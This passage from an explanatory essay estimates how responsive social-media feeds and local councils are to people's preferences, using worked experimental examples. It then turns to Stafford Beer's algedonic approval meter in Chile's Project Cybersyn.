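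Let $\bar X$ be the share of each group that wants astronomy videos and $\bar O$ the average share of astronomy videos in their feeds. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{\bar O_{\text{astronomy}}-\bar O_{\text{book-keeping}}}{\bar X_{\text{astronomy}}-\bar X_{\text{book-keeping}}}$$

If 30 per cent of the astronomy group want such videos and 10 per cent of the others do, and the shares in their feeds are 1.8 and 1.0 per cent, the result is

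$$\hat R=\frac{0.018-0.010}{0.30-0.10}=0.04$$

A user who comes to want astronomy videos would see 4 percentage points more of them, or about 12 extra in a day of 300 videos. If the share of astronomy videos varies between users with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the margin of error gives a plausible range of about 2 to 6 points for the difference between the feeds. That is precise enough to distinguish a feed that responds to what the user wants from one that does not.

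The calculation assumes that the course affects the feed only by changing what people want. That assumption would be wrong if students looked up the teacher's videos as homework. The estimate is also an average over only the people whose interest the course changed, so it doesn't cover those who found the course dull.

The same design could also produce a negative estimate. Researchers could help a random half of users review a month of their own viewing, with enough time to decide what they would like less of. Suppose the share who want gossip videos falls from 50 to 30 per cent, but these users now stop to argue in the comments, and gossip rises from 20 to 20.6 per cent of their feeds. The estimate would be −0.03. Judged by engagement, the feed would appear to be giving these users what they wanted.

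Laws are much harder to study in this way. Suppose researchers ran an information campaign in a random half of 200 towns, and it raised support for night buses there from 40 to 50 per cent. If the share of councils that paid for night buses rose from 20 to 23 per cent, the responsiveness would be 0.3. But with 100 towns in each group, the typical error in that 3-point difference would be nearly 6 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 towns in each group, more than most countries have.

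A cheaper experiment could test one step of the chain. Researchers could survey every town about night buses and send the results to a random half of the councils. If those councils then followed opinion more closely than the rest, part of the problem was that councils did not know what residents wanted. Otherwise, collecting more data about residents would probably not help.

### Clicks that change outcomes without endorsement

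Clicks determine much of what a feed shows next, which creators earn a living and what advertisers pay, so it may seem unreasonable to deny that the people who click have influence.

Behavioural data can affect an outcome without expressing a preference about it. For example, General Motors drivers may have changed their own premiums by braking hard, because data about their braking allegedly reached insurers. But this gave them no say in insurance pricing, since they would have braked the same way whatever they thought about premiums.

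A small calculation separates the two. Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of the posts she endorses and 40 per cent of those she doesn't, and each click brings her five more posts of the same kind. Endorsing a post raises the chance of a click by 20 percentage points, so on average it brings her

$$(0.6-0.4)\times5=1$$

extra post. A tally that credited her with everything her clicks caused would count five posts for each click, including the ones she made by mistake. If she clicked on everything at the same rate, her clicks would still bring five posts each, and her endorsement would bring none.

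The objection is right about that one post. If a woman clicks on cookery content because she likes seeing it, and is then shown more, her preference has influenced her feed, even if she didn't mean the click as an instruction. Some users also deliberately like posts to train their feeds. An analyst who measures responsiveness will capture both kinds of influence without having to decide which clicks were sincere.

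A platform could measure the effect of the clicks alone by ignoring a random sample of them and comparing the resulting feeds. This would be a good test of how much the data matters to the platform, but the experiment with the astronomy course is still needed to find out how much the user matters.

### Stafford Beer's approval meter

A channel can also carry very few bits, almost all of them about preferences. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hired Stafford Beer, a British specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes his main task as designing Project Cybersyn, a system for managing the nationalised industries. Allende insisted that it be decentralising and give workers a part in management.

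Beer also wanted to hear from citizens. The Nation, drawing on an essay by Evgeny Morozov, describes a dial that people would turn in their living rooms, from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The television network would carry the readings to the government, which could see the national total at any moment and learn whether its policies were working. Beer called the device an algedonic meter, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Beckett, in *santiago dreaming*, reports that Beer's teenage son Simon built the meters from radio parts and cardboard, and that users would turn the dial to show how happy they were with a political proposal.

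If a viewer can tell 16 positions of the dial apart, each setting holds at most four bits, or 0.05% of what the platform in the earlier example stores about a single video. But she turns the dial to give her opinion of the proposal, so most of those four bits probably concern what she thinks of it. Sampling the dial 100 times a second would produce a huge file, as it did with the motion sensor, but the extra samples would add nothing about her opinion except any changes of mind.

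The meter would have had its own faults. It was meant to capture raw reactions, which may depend more on how well a speech is delivered than on the policy it describes, and a person's opinion might be different the next morning. Adding up the readings hides disagreement, because a country split evenly between very happy and very unhappy people has the same total as one where everybody is indifferent. It also rewards exaggeration, since a household that always turned the dial as far as it would go would count for more than one that answered candidly.

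On the other hand, a government that received only the total could not tell who was unhappy, so it would be hard to use the meter against individuals. That protection would have depended on how officials ran the system. Cybersyn's designers meant to give each factory time to fix a problem before anyone higher up heard of it, but the staff alerted the factory and the central office at the same time, according to *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's history.

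Nobody found out how the meter would have worked in practice. According to Shalizi, the team built only a handful of prototypes, and the scheme was never realistic. The military stopped work on Cybersyn after overthrowing Allende on 11 September 1973.

Even a perfect meter would not have guaranteed citizens any influence, because the government could have seen the reading fall and changed nothing. Shalizi makes this point about the economic side of the project, which he compares to a modern dashboard of performance indicators. He writes that the politics of such a system depend on who sees the information, who makes the decisions and whom the decision-makers have to answer to. If Chileans had turned their dials towards misery during a broadcast about food rationing, their responsiveness score would have depended on what then happened to the rations.
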